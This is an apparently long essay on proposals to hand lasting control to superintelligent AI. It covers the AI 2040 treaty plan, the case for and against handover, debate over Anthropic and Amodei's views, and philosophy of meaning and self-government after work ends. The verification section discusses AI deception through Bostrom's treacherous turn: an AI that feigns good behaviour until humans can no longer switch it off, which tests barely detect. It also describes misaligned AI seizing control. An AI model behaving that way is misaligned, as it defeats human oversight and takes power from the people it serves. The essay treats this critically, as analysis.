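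The plan begins with an agreement between the United States and China. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted decisively. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of their podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the two countries ban runaway "intelligence explosions" driven by recursive self-improvement, and each can verify that the other complies. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, an analysis of the scenario, describes the result as a compute treaty that replaces voluntary promises by companies. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is more practical to regulate than algorithms, which can fit on a memory stick, because inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use.

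About a decade of slower and more transparent development follows. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants to use this time to solve alignment, distribute the benefits of AI and keep unprecedented power out of the hands of a few people. Governments also limit the production of robots. The plan is meant to keep the process reversible throughout.

This would be slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. A footnote quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement puts the growth of world output during the 2030s at "roughly 200x orders of magnitude", which evidently means two hundredfold, or about 70 per cent a year. A "Citizen's Dividend" would raise the average person's real wealth by a similar factor. By the mid-2030s, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work, compared with nearly half today.

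Teslo regards a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 as the most concrete account of handover available. The AI systems that gained control would come after ten years of alignment research, in a world where two rival governments had learned to inspect each other's work and power was more widely spread. These are real safeguards, but they apply only before the handover, as does the ability to reverse course. The plan would let people decide later and with better information, but a handover of lasting control would still be irreversible.

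The preparatory decade might also be harder to reverse than it looks. With 92 per cent of Americans outside paid work, humans would have stopped being the main actors in production well before anyone handed over government. Turning back in 2037 would mean asking people to give up most of their income and return to jobs that many had forgotten how to do and some had never learned. Voters might refuse, even if the government still had the legal power to reverse course.

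The same reader questioned the plan's politics, because the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will think like the AI safety community, which treats policy on AI and policy on China as inseparable. The reader also found no scenario in which the US government takes over the AI companies, although the Defense Production Act might give it the authority. That possibility deserves more attention, because a government that owned every leading AI company would have the kind of concentrated power that the plan is meant to prevent.

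### Better than the alternatives?

Many people who accept handover do so without enthusiasm. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought it "still much better" than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. By his reasoning, handover needn't be ideal if the alternatives are worse, and its defenders can point to three that look very bad.

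If several companies and countries can build superintelligence, one of them may build a misaligned system, whose aims have little to do with human welfare, and that system may take control without human consent. An aligned AI already in charge might be able to prevent this when human governments could not.

Another reason to entrust the future to a benevolent AI is the risk of human dictatorship. An AI that faithfully obeys its owner could give that owner more power than any past tyrant had. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania within days in December 1989 once the army turned against him. An obedient army of machines would not turn, and AI-designed medicine might remove death as a limit on a tyrant's rule. Someone worried about this could reasonably prefer an AI that cares about everyone to one that obeys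 a particular person.

The remaining alternative is never to build superintelligence. About sixty million people die each year, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure, so a permanent ban could lead to a great many preventable deaths. Governments would also have to enforce the ban for centuries, with the power to inspect every chip factory and large data centre, and a single secret project might undo it. *AI 2040* holds that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it, Axios reported. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but suspects that, if superintelligence is built, every alternative is worse or too unstable to last.

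A fair comparison with the alternatives would include all the ways an attempted handover might fail, which makes handover look less favourable. People might hand control to an AI that only seems benevolent and end up under a misaligned AI. If the AI's developer has secretly shaped its aims to suit himself, handover becomes a disguised dictatorship.

The list of alternatives is also incomplete. Permanent abstention is the most extreme form of waiting, and the objections to it may not apply to a thirty-year delay. People might use very capable AI advisers for a long time without giving them lasting control. Anyone who thinks such arrangements would soon give way to one of the three bad outcomes needs a separate argument for that.

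### Whether anyone could verify an AI's benevolence

Teslo asks how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. The question is especially pressing if people could not take back control after misjudging the AI.

Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with more weight than traffic will ever put on it, but there is no equivalent test for an AI that is to govern the world. If testers gave the AI real and unlimited power, they couldn't take it back if the AI failed. A test with simulated power would be reassuring only if the AI believed the power was real or would behave the same way regardless.

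The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the underlying problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it the "treacherous turn". A benevolent AI behaves well while humans can still switch it off. So does an AI that wants power for its own purposes and is clever enough to wait. Good behaviour is the most plentiful evidence people have, and it barely distinguishes between these two cases. Probability theory makes this precise:

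odds of benevolence after a test = odds before × P(pass | benevolent) / P(pass | pretending)

If a benevolent AI passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a pretender passes it 95 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the AI is benevolent by only 1.04. A thousand similar tests may add little, because an AI that can fool one can probably fool the rest.

Researchers may be able to judge an AI's benevolence better by examining its internal workings as well as its behaviour. But a superintelligence might be too complex for people to understand without help from other AIs, and people would then have to establish that those AIs were honest. Even if researchers correctly judged an AI to be benevolent, its aims could change as it rewrote itself over the following centuries.

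Alexander recommends the God arrangement only if people have already determined that the AI is fully aligned, so the difficulty of determining this doesn't refute him. But if people can never determine this, his conclusion gives nobody a reason to hand over control.

A defender can still argue for a handover by comparing the AI with the alternatives. Nobody verifies that a president or a general is benevolent either, and people still have to give power to someone. On this argument, the AI only has to be a better bet than the alternatives, which does not require certainty. If a successful handover is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0, people should hand over power when *p*, the probability that the AI is benevolent, is greater than *v*, the value of the best alternative on the same scale. Someone who gave humanity only a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster on its own might accept an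 AI with a 60 per cent chance of being benevolent.

But one of the alternatives is to wait and learn more. Let *r* be the risk of a catastrophe during another year of waiting, and *p′* the probability of benevolence that a handover would have after a further year of research. Waiting is then better whenever

(1 − *r*) × *p′* > *p*.

If *p* is 90 per cent and the annual risk is 1 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile if research raises *p* to 91 per cent. If the annual risk is 5 per cent, research has to raise *p* to nearly 95 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the two sides would need to agree on the annual risk and on how much a year of research would raise *p*. People who think each year of delay is very dangerous will want to hand over early, and those who expect rapid progress in understanding AI will want to wait. A treaty like the one in *AI 2040* would strengthen the case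 for waiting, because it would reduce the annual risk while research continued.

The calculation also shows a weakness in the reply. People can only estimate *p*, and a highly persuasive AI could raise their estimate without being any more benevolent. As the AI becomes more capable, the estimate will become less trustworthy and people will be more tempted to hand over control.

Defenders can avoid part of the problem by choosing a less drastic arrangement. Making Claude president would require less proof than making it God, because voters could remove a bad president at the end of its term. People would still have to verify that the AI would leave office.

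So the objection is strong against any irreversible handover that relies mainly on an AI's good behaviour. It does not rule out that other kinds of evidence could be enough, but those who want such a handover have yet to describe that evidence, and they should supply it before asking anyone to accept one.

### How many people support handover

The most widely repeated figure comes from Teslo. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had been living in San Francisco for three weeks and had spent them talking to people in and around the companies, so her estimate is an informed impression rather than a poll result. She could easily have met an unusual group, or heard more from people with striking opinions.

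It is also unclear what the people she counted believe. She describes some who would welcome a benevolent superintelligence and others who are resigned to one. Williams repeats her figure as the share of the AI safety community that *supports* handover, which is a stronger claim. Depending on the definition, the employee who saw no other option might count as a handoverist or as someone who expects handover but is unhappy about it. A useful survey would ask people separately whether they expect handover and whether they would choose it if humans could safely remain in charge.

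Other evidence suggests that the view is common but doesn't show how common. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it is good. People familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic also told Mills that some employees there have reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Those employees could be most of the company or a few dozen people. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic, and Mills's other sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check either account.

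Parekh cites Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff", though this doesn't mean he wants one. Some people at the leading companies oppose a handoff. Mowshowitz notes that Boaz Barak of OpenAI, for example, wants humans to remain in control and proposes using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, now has overly close ties with the companies building AI and is too receptive to handover.

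### Dario Amodei's disavowal

In the dispute over who supports handover, Amodei answered Mills's report in a long post on X on 25 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "absurd to suggest" that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He rejected the argument that better services would justify handing over the state, writing that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently.

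*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes handing governance to AI but has mixed views on letting it carry out tasks such as driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. He said that this kind of automation would often be desirable and would save many lives, but that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, either to protect jobs or to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself.

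There is good evidence that this position is not new. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies, found the post consistent with Amodei's other public statements. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes Amodei pointing to hundreds of pages of essays in which a constant theme is that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. Lovely is unpersuaded for a different reason. He thinks trying to replace people with machines is itself incompatible with democracy, because nobody voted for it.

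Williams doubts the disavowal, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Some of the record supports him. Mills reported that a slide describing Anthropic's "vision for a better world", which emerged during litigation, referred to a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei's remark about turning life-critical decisions over to AI also supports his reading. According to Parekh, Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation of great abundance, and humans live well in their care.

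This evidence is inconclusive. Mowshowitz traces the slide that comes closest to endorsing handover to a 2023 presentation, and doubts that it went through full corporate approval or expressed Amodei's own view. An AI could also make life-critical decisions in an operating theatre without governing anyone. The economy Amodei sketched in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where AI systems distribute resources, is harder to defend, because deciding who gets what across a whole society looks much more like governing than completing a task. He offered it as one possibility, but it conflicts with the distinction he drew in November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

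Amodei's public position is therefore clear, though some of his earlier ideas don't fit it well. Williams also infers what Amodei privately believes, but there is too little published evidence to draw a confident conclusion about that.

Anthropic had gone public the week before and had an obvious commercial interest in denying an unpopular view, just as its rivals had in associating Anthropic with it. Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

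That complaint has some merit, since all of these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, but it also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of its code in September. Mowshowitz concludes that most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted and have no better plan.

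## A good human life without being needed

If machines did all the useful work, people would have a great deal of free time, whether humans or machines governed. Several writers think people could live very well this way. They accept that nothing would depend on human effort any more, but argue that most of what makes a life good would survive.

### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought the struggle for subsistence might be nearly over by then if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He granted that people also want to outdo their neighbours, and that no amount of wealth will satisfy that wish. But he thought their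 other needs had a limit, and that once people reached it they would prefer to spend their energy on something else.

Humanity would then face what Keynes called its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He dreaded the adjustment because evolution had shaped human instincts for the struggle to survive, and he thought a general "nervous breakdown" might follow when the struggle ended. His evidence came from the rich, whom he regarded as an advance guard for everyone else. He thought most of those with an independent income and no duties or ties had failed disastrously at this problem. He also described well-off wives who no longer had to cook, clean or mend and could find nothing they enjoyed more.

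Keynes expected people to learn to live with leisure. He thought three hours of work a day would keep most of them contented for a long time. He joked that the "purposive" man loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and in truth only the kittens' kittens. With more leisure, people might lose this habit of treating everything as preparation for something later.

Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, says in *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024) that Keynes was about right on income but badly wrong on working hours. Average real income per head in rich countries has risen roughly fivefold since 1930, but the full-time working week has fallen only from about 50 hours to about 40. Skidelsky suggests that hours have not fallen further because people want things because others have them, many workers have not shared in the gains, and jobs give people an identity. In a world without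 work, people who had worked long hours only to pay the rent would probably be glad to stop, but those who got their identity from their jobs might not be, even on full pay.

Keynes also assumed that a few hours of necessary work would remain for people, and that those who were comfortable could keep working to help others who were still poor. Superintelligence might do both kinds of work instead.

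### Bostrom's "solved world"

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if superintelligence went well. He imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort. In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander contrasts this with most older utopias, where people still get sick and die but have good free hospitals.

Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a fairly superficial problem. According to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls it "shallow redundancy" and would deal with it by building a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy conversation, art, sport and nature. A man without a job still has practical reasons to do things. He has to run if he wants a healthy heart and study if he wants to speak Italian, and his daughter needs his help with her reading.

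"Deep redundancy" would remove these reasons too. Tiny machines could exercise the man's body while he slept, and an AI could edit his brain so that he woke up speaking Italian. His daughter might learn to read faster from an artificial tutor than from him. Parenting is harder to make redundant than running, because a child may want her father's attention in particular, but much of the practical need for parenting could still disappear.

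Bostrom answers the threat of futility with what The Independent calls "five rings of defence". He gives them in this order:

1. *Hedonic valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. People could feel far better than anyone does now, and pleasure does not require them to be useful.
2. *Experience texture* is what fills the experience. A person could take pleasure in natural beauty or quantum physics, and an enhanced mind might appreciate both more fully than ours can.
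3. *Autotelic activity* is activity that people value for its own sake. They could sing and dance as well as listen and watch.
4. *Artificial purpose* is an aim that someone takes on in order to have something to strive for. Nobody needs to climb Everest, but a woman who has decided to climb it has a practical reason to train.
5. *Sociocultural entanglement* covers aims that arise from people's ties to one another and to their traditions. If a man wants to give his friend something he made with his own hands, he cannot ask a machine to make it.

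Artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement give people practical reasons to make an effort again, because the goal includes doing the thing themselves. Some paid work might also survive in this way. *What will remain for people to do* argues that customers may prefer some goods and services to be produced without automation, and that people may insist on human judgement in some moral decisions.

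Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never establishes how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, which people could no longer do if their effort were entirely redundant. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than we have. This is plausibly part of a meaningful life, but most people admire a nurse more than someone who is deeply moved by nursing, and Bostrom does not show that they are wrong.

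### Suits and the mountain with a cable car

Bostrom's artificial purposes closely resemble games. The philosopher Bernard Suits had already defended a life of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue named after the insect in Aesop's fable that played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A woman who climbs a mountain that has a cable car can illustrate the three parts of his full definition.

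Her *prelusory goal* is to stand on the summit. "Prelusory" means "before the game", and she could reach this goal without playing, as the cable car passengers do.

The *constitutive rules* forbid the most efficient means, so she has to go up on foot. Within that restriction she can be as efficient as she likes, and she will probably look for the best route.

The *lusory attitude* is her willingness to accept the rules because they make the climb possible. If she had left her coat at the top and the cable car had broken down, she might walk up the same path as an errand, wishing she didn't have to. The philosopher Thomas Hurka wrote in the New Statesman (2019) that a real climber would refuse a helicopter ride.

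The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that adding needless obstacles is "a decidedly irrational thing to do" except in a game. In his utopia, machines provide whatever anyone wants, so every obstacle is needless. Suits concluded that people there would do nothing but play games, and that playing games was therefore the highest good. One of his characters could order houses by telepathy but builds them by carpentry, because carpentry takes more skill.

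John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), calls activities like this "games by default", ordinary jobs that become games once nobody needs to do them. "Games by design", such as chess, are games in any society. Danaher was responding to the philosopher Christopher Yorke, who finds Suits's utopia unintelligible. Suits wanted people to start designing games for this utopia now but did not describe them, and Yorke thinks most existing games would be unsuitable. Boxing causes lasting injury, and Diplomacy requires players to lie. Noughts and crosses is boring once you know the solution, and even chess might become boring for people with endless time to study it.

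Danaher answers that better medicine could repair the boxers, that bluffing is not really lying when every player expects it, and that people could move on when a game bored them. He adds that even if machines solve a game, humans may not be able to learn the solution. Chess supports his view so far, since people still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

### Why difficulty might be good

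In *Games and the Good*, an exchange with John Tasioulas, Hurka argues that playing a good game is one of the things worth doing for its own sake. He rejects Suits's stronger claim that games are the highest good, which is hard to believe.

Hurka argues that difficulty itself has value. Most people regard building a successful business as an achievement, but not tying a shoelace, and the main difference is that building a business is hard. He also compares achievement with knowledge. A person who knows something has a mind that matches the world, while a person who achieves something has made the world match her mind. A life of simulated success would lack both knowledge and achievement.

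He offers a simple model of how achievements add up. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the climber reaches the summit by crossing a glacier and then climbing a ridge, and that each of these required two smaller achievements, such as finding a safe line between the crevasses. The four smaller achievements count for one unit each, the glacier and the ridge for three each, and the summit for seven:

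(4 × 1) + (2 × 3) + 7 = 17.

Seven unconnected achievements would be worth only seven units, and a passenger who reached the top by pressing a button might get one. Hurka calls the model artificial, but it explains how a climb with a trivial goal can have value through the way its parts fit together. He argues that a climber who enjoys the difficulty for its own sake adds a further good, because it is good to love good things for what makes them good.

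Hurka may give achievement too much importance. In the same exchange, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that includes both. The disagreement matters for a world of leisure because untalented and easily discouraged people might do rather badly there if achievement is what counts. Someone who has played tennis badly every Sunday for thirty years could do well if play counts too.

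### Danaher's cyborg and virtual utopias

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work but worries about what else will end with it. He thinks work is bad for most people, even many who enjoy it. In a companion chapter, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), he blames the institutions around work more than the tasks themselves. He argues that jobs are increasingly insecure, employers have too much unchecked power, and people organise much of their lives around staying employable.

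Machines capable of abolishing drudgery could also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which give many people's lives a purpose. Danaher treats this as a paradox, because the automation that would free people from work might also spoil what they wanted to do with their freedom.

Newer evidence makes the paradox more pressing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares 417 occupations using 2013 and 2023 estimates of how easily machines could do them. In the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs tended to be the least satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, that relationship weakened or even reversed, and teachers and therapists were among those exposed. The estimates measure exposure to automation, and people in exposed jobs may keep them. Still, the findings undermine the hope that machines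 will take only the dull work.

One of the two responses to automation that Danaher considers is a *cyborg utopia*, in which people merge with technology to keep up with machines. They might continue to make discoveries and explore space. According to Vector's review of *Automation and Utopia*, they would also remain valuable members of the economy. Danaher sees this as a drawback because it could return them to the work he wants them to leave. The technology might also arrive too late or never.

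Danaher prefers a *virtual utopia*, in which people leave production, science and the relief of suffering largely to machines and spend their time on games, crafts, family and friends. The word "virtual" is slightly misleading, because a carpenter's workshop would qualify as well as a computer simulation. He thinks craft would improve once nobody had to make a living from it. A furniture-maker could spend a month on one joint if it needed that long.

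Choosing between these utopias partly means choosing whether humans remain the main actors. Cyborgs might still shape events, though people disagree about whether they would be human. In the virtual utopia, humans give up that role and live well without it. Someone who hates her job has good reason to agree with Danaher, but a biologist who loves hers might accept the risks of becoming a cyborg to keep doing it. In his review of the book, *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019), John Fanning wished that Danaher had said more about studying for the sake of knowledge, which would appeal to many people who do not care for games.

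### The Culture, and Amodei on meaning

The standard picture of humans living happily under kindly machines comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012. The Culture's citizens live for centuries without money or compulsory work. They compose, travel, fall in love, throw parties and take up dangerous sports, while machines called Minds take care of everything essential.

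In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write a piece that people would take for his. It could, so he asks what the point of composing is. The Mind answers much as Suits would have, comparing him to climbers who struggle up a mountain for days and find a party at the summit that came by aircraft. The climbers could have flown too if all they had wanted was the view.

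Other passages in the novels give some reason to doubt that people can flourish without being needed. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's greatest players and is bored. He recovers his passion when he travels to a cruel empire where success in a game determines who rules. Dario Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* with this novel, and takes Gurgeh's victory to show that the Culture's values are a winning strategy. But Gurgeh also has to leave utopia to find a game with something at stake. In an appendix to *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within was "the urge not to feel useless", and that it satisfied this desire by trying to improve less fortunate civilisations. We cannot learn from novels how real people would behave, but even Banks, who plainly loved the society he had invented, thought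 it needed someone else to help.

Amodei's essay also discusses work and meaning, but only briefly because, he says, he lacks clear answers. He suspects that hunter-gatherers would have found our lives meaningless without the hunt. He thinks it is probably a mistake to believe that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better. Most people, he notes, are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming, video games and trying to cycle faster up a mountain, although others are much better at each. He thinks people could still spend years on a very difficult project, and he expects meaning to come mostly from human relationships anyway.

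The comparison with ordinary people overlooks that they are still needed even when others are better at their work. An average nurse's patients need her because the best nurse in the world cannot be on every ward, but an AI could be. Being worse than someone else is therefore much easier to live with than being unnecessary. Amodei's cycling is a better example, because nobody needs him to cycle.

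Amodei finds the economic problem harder than the problem of meaning. Under comparative advantage, people can sell their labour even to someone who is better at everything, as long as that person's time is worth more elsewhere. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that this may not protect people if AI is thousands of times more productive, because even tiny transaction costs could make it not worthwhile to trade with them. People who spent their time swimming and cycling would then need someone else to support them financially.

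The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects people alive today to have more meaning than they can comfortably deal with, rather than too little, because the stakes of the coming decades will be so high. That may be true of the transition, but it would not help people born after it.

### Whether invented difficulties are serious enough

A doctor sits up all night with a child who may die. In a later century, another doctor does the same, with equal skill, for a child whom a machine could cure at the press of a button. Many people would feel that the second doctor's night was worth much less, even if it was just as hard, and some would find it grotesque.

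Hurka largely agrees. If two activities are equally difficult and one frees a nation while the other wins a chess tournament, he thinks the first is better in itself as well as in its results. He uses Parfit's example of someone who devotes his life to preserving Venice. If Venice survives because of him, his life has gone better than if the city had been destroyed. In a utopia where pressing a button meets any need, people could go through the motions of farming and medicine, but they would never have the good of feeding or curing someone who would otherwise have stayed hungry or sick.

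He does not conclude that utopia would be worse overall. The philosopher G. E. Moore observed in 1903 that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, because it would contain no real pain. Compassion is a great good, but nobody sensible would keep children ill so that others could feel it. Similarly, the doctor's night had its special value only because the child was in danger, and she would have pressed the button.

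This reply is very strong where human effort matters because someone is suffering. It is less convincing for pure mathematics, where nobody has to suffer if people take a century to find a proof themselves. A society could ask its machines to leave some problems alone. But if mathematicians could get the answer whenever they liked, their ignorance would be a voluntary obstacle, and their research would become a game.

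In reply, Danaher doubts that anyone can rank good lives in a single order, since people who pursue great causes often neglect their friends and families. He also argues that withdrawal might be a duty. The safety argument for self-driving cars could come to apply to medicine, and a doctor who insisted on practising would then endanger patients for her own fulfilment.

Danaher also argues that what happens in games is real. Players acquire real skills, make real friends and feel real pain, and only the outcome is trivial. This answers the objection that a life of games would be a kind of illusion, but not the objection that the outcome is trivial, because Danaher defines games as having trivial outcomes. He can fairly point to the amateurs who play sports every week that will never make them rich or famous. But most of them also have jobs, or children, or someone else who needs them, so their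 devotion shows that games can be an excellent part of a life without showing whether they could be nearly all of it.

Players could raise the stakes themselves. A climber who switches off her rescue drone risks death, and that risk will make her concentrate. But it does not make the summit more worth reaching, and her friends might reasonably think she is being foolish.

Machines can also spoil games. A friend of Zhou's spent a couple of days giving Claude instructions and set a world record for a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. He had never run the game before. Zhou watched and felt that he did not want this future. By Suits's definition, the friend was not really playing, because he wanted the record and took the efficient route to it, much as a tourist takes the cable car up a mountain. Players can ban such help, as chess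 tournaments do, but a ban protects only those who care more about playing than about having won.

The best reply to the objection may come from Bostrom's fifth ring, because some difficulties involving other people are not invented. A man who has wronged his brother has to apologise himself, even if a machine could write him a better apology, and he may dread it for weeks.

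## The case for humans continuing to govern themselves

Some people think governing, like apologising, is something people have to do for themselves. They may be happy to let machines build houses and find cures, but they want people to keep deciding how to live together, even if machines would decide better.

Much of the usual case for self-government is that it protects people from neglect and mistreatment by their rulers. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for those interests themselves. Amartya Sen later observed that no functioning democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a major famine, because a government that must face voters and journalists has a strong reason to feed the hungry. But people would not need this protection from a ruler that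 never neglected or mistreated them.

We can separate objections to a bad ruler from objections to having a ruler at all by assuming that an AI is perfectly benevolent and extremely competent. We also assume that everyone knows this, although people may never be able to know it.

### Mill's good despot

Mill disagreed with the common saying of his day that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He argued that goodness would not be enough, because the despot would also have to know what was happening in every district and choose honest officials for all of them. Even if a despot could do this, Mill wrote, the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

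Mill judged a government partly by how well it managed public business and partly by its effect on the character and abilities of its citizens. He thought even a good despot would fail the second test, for these reasons:

1. Most people will not think hard about a question unless their answer might have some practical effect.
2. Under a despot, the subjects' opinions about public affairs have no effect.
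3. Most subjects will therefore stop thinking about public affairs, although a few scholars may carry on for love of the subject.
4. People who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it, and their sympathies shrink to their families and private business.

Mill thought that serving on juries and in parish offices educates citizens. A shopkeeper on a jury has to weigh the interests of strangers and set aside his own preferences, which running a shop seldom requires.

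The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville had described a similar danger in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined a government that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent, but would keep its citizens in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. Tocqueville didn't think elections would prevent this, because citizens would come out of their dependence only long enough to choose their masters.

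Both men made predictions about psychology, and the evidence is mixed. The Swedish state looks after its citizens from birth to old age, much as Tocqueville feared, yet more than 80 per cent of Swedish voters turn out at general elections. This counts against Tocqueville more than Mill, since Swedes can still remove their government. Mill was probably too gloomy about the intellect, since chess players study for years although nothing outside chess depends on the result. But playing chess does not teach people to weigh a stranger's interests, so his fear that people would stop caring about public affairs is harder to dismiss.

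A perfectly benevolent AI would notice if its subjects were becoming passive, and might give some decisions back to them. If Mill is right that people need their choices to have real effects, the AI would have to let them make some real mistakes. His argument about character therefore gives the AI a reason to share power, perhaps a lot of it, but doesn't show that people should refuse to have such a ruler.

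Mill's own career illustrates the weakness. He worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and thought despotism legitimate over peoples he considered unready for self-government, including Indians. A superintelligence might reasonably see a wider gap between itself and us than Mill saw between Englishmen and Indians. However, Mill allowed such rule only as a means of "training the people to walk alone", so his reasoning would not justify handing over power permanently.

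### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defends freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is used kindly. His standard example is a slave whose master is so good-natured that he never interferes. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly unfree, because everything he does depends on his master's permission. The slave would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference. Pettit's objection to such power does not depend on what happens to people's characters.

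Pettit strengthened the argument in a 2011 paper about Isaiah Berlin, who had compared a person's options to doors. Berlin denied that a prisoner is free just because he wants to stay in his cell, since otherwise any prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. For Berlin, the doors a person doesn't want to use must be open too. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but can shut any of them. If the prisoner counted as free whenever the doorkeeper was in a good mood, he could free himself by flattery, which seems just as absurd. Pettit concludes that a free person's doors must be open whatever anyone else wants.

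The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this to AI in "Friendly AI will still be our master" (2024). He begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow points out that the pets of kind owners are still pets. If a superintelligence had the power to interfere in people's choices without regard for their interests, it would dominate them even if it never used that power. Making it friendly would not change this, so he thinks people who expect research to produce superintelligence should reconsider whether to do the research.

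Sparrow's conclusion would hold even if engineers fixed an AI's benevolence so firmly that it could never act against people's interests. One could object that such an AI lacks the power he describes. Unlike a human master, who might wake up in a bad mood, it would always behave well, so its subjects would have no reason to flatter it. But it would still have to decide what people's interests are in every new case, and when it disagreed with the people concerned, it would get its way. For Pettit, a power stops dominating people when they share control of it, and here any control would have belonged to engineers who might be long dead. People would share control if they could still correct the AI, but then it would no longer be their master.

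Another objection is that the standard is impossible to meet. Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that any individual is at the mercy of a large enough group of neighbours, so if unchecked power alone makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's more modest test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Citizens with good laws and a few allies can often pass it. No combination of people could stand up to a superintelligence that controlled every army, so the inequality of power would be far greater than any between neighbours.

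Parekh hopes for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, without any one or two in charge. This would help if people controlled the AIs, but otherwise the AIs would still control people, however many AIs there were.

The objection that humans would be dominated holds up better than any other if their rulers are assumed to be perfectly benevolent, but it is hard to say how much domination would matter. A woman of forty whose father can veto anything she buys, but never does, would still want her own bank account, partly because he might change, or die and leave the power to her brother. If neither could happen, she would probably still mind, though perhaps not enough to give up much for her independence.

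### Agency apart from welfare

Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in 1985 as "Well-Being, Agency and Freedom", distinguish a person's well-being from her agency, or pursuit of her own aims. They also distinguish what she achieves in each from what she is free to achieve. One of these four can increase while another decreases. If a woman eating lunch by a river hears a stranger shouting for help and realises that she is close enough to save him, she gains the freedom to do something important, but her well-being falls sharply.

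A ruler that attended only to well-being might therefore deprive people of something valuable while making their lives go better. But a benevolent AI could care about agency as well, and Sen's distinction between controlling a decision and having *effective power* over it suggests how it might promote agency. An unconscious patient controls nothing, but if her doctor chooses a treatment because she would have chosen it, the outcome still follows her will. Sen thought that much of our freedom is like this. For example, public officials keep cholera out of the water, which lets people live as they choose without having to do that work themselves. An AI that faithfully carried out everyone's considered wishes might give them more effective power than any parliament has.

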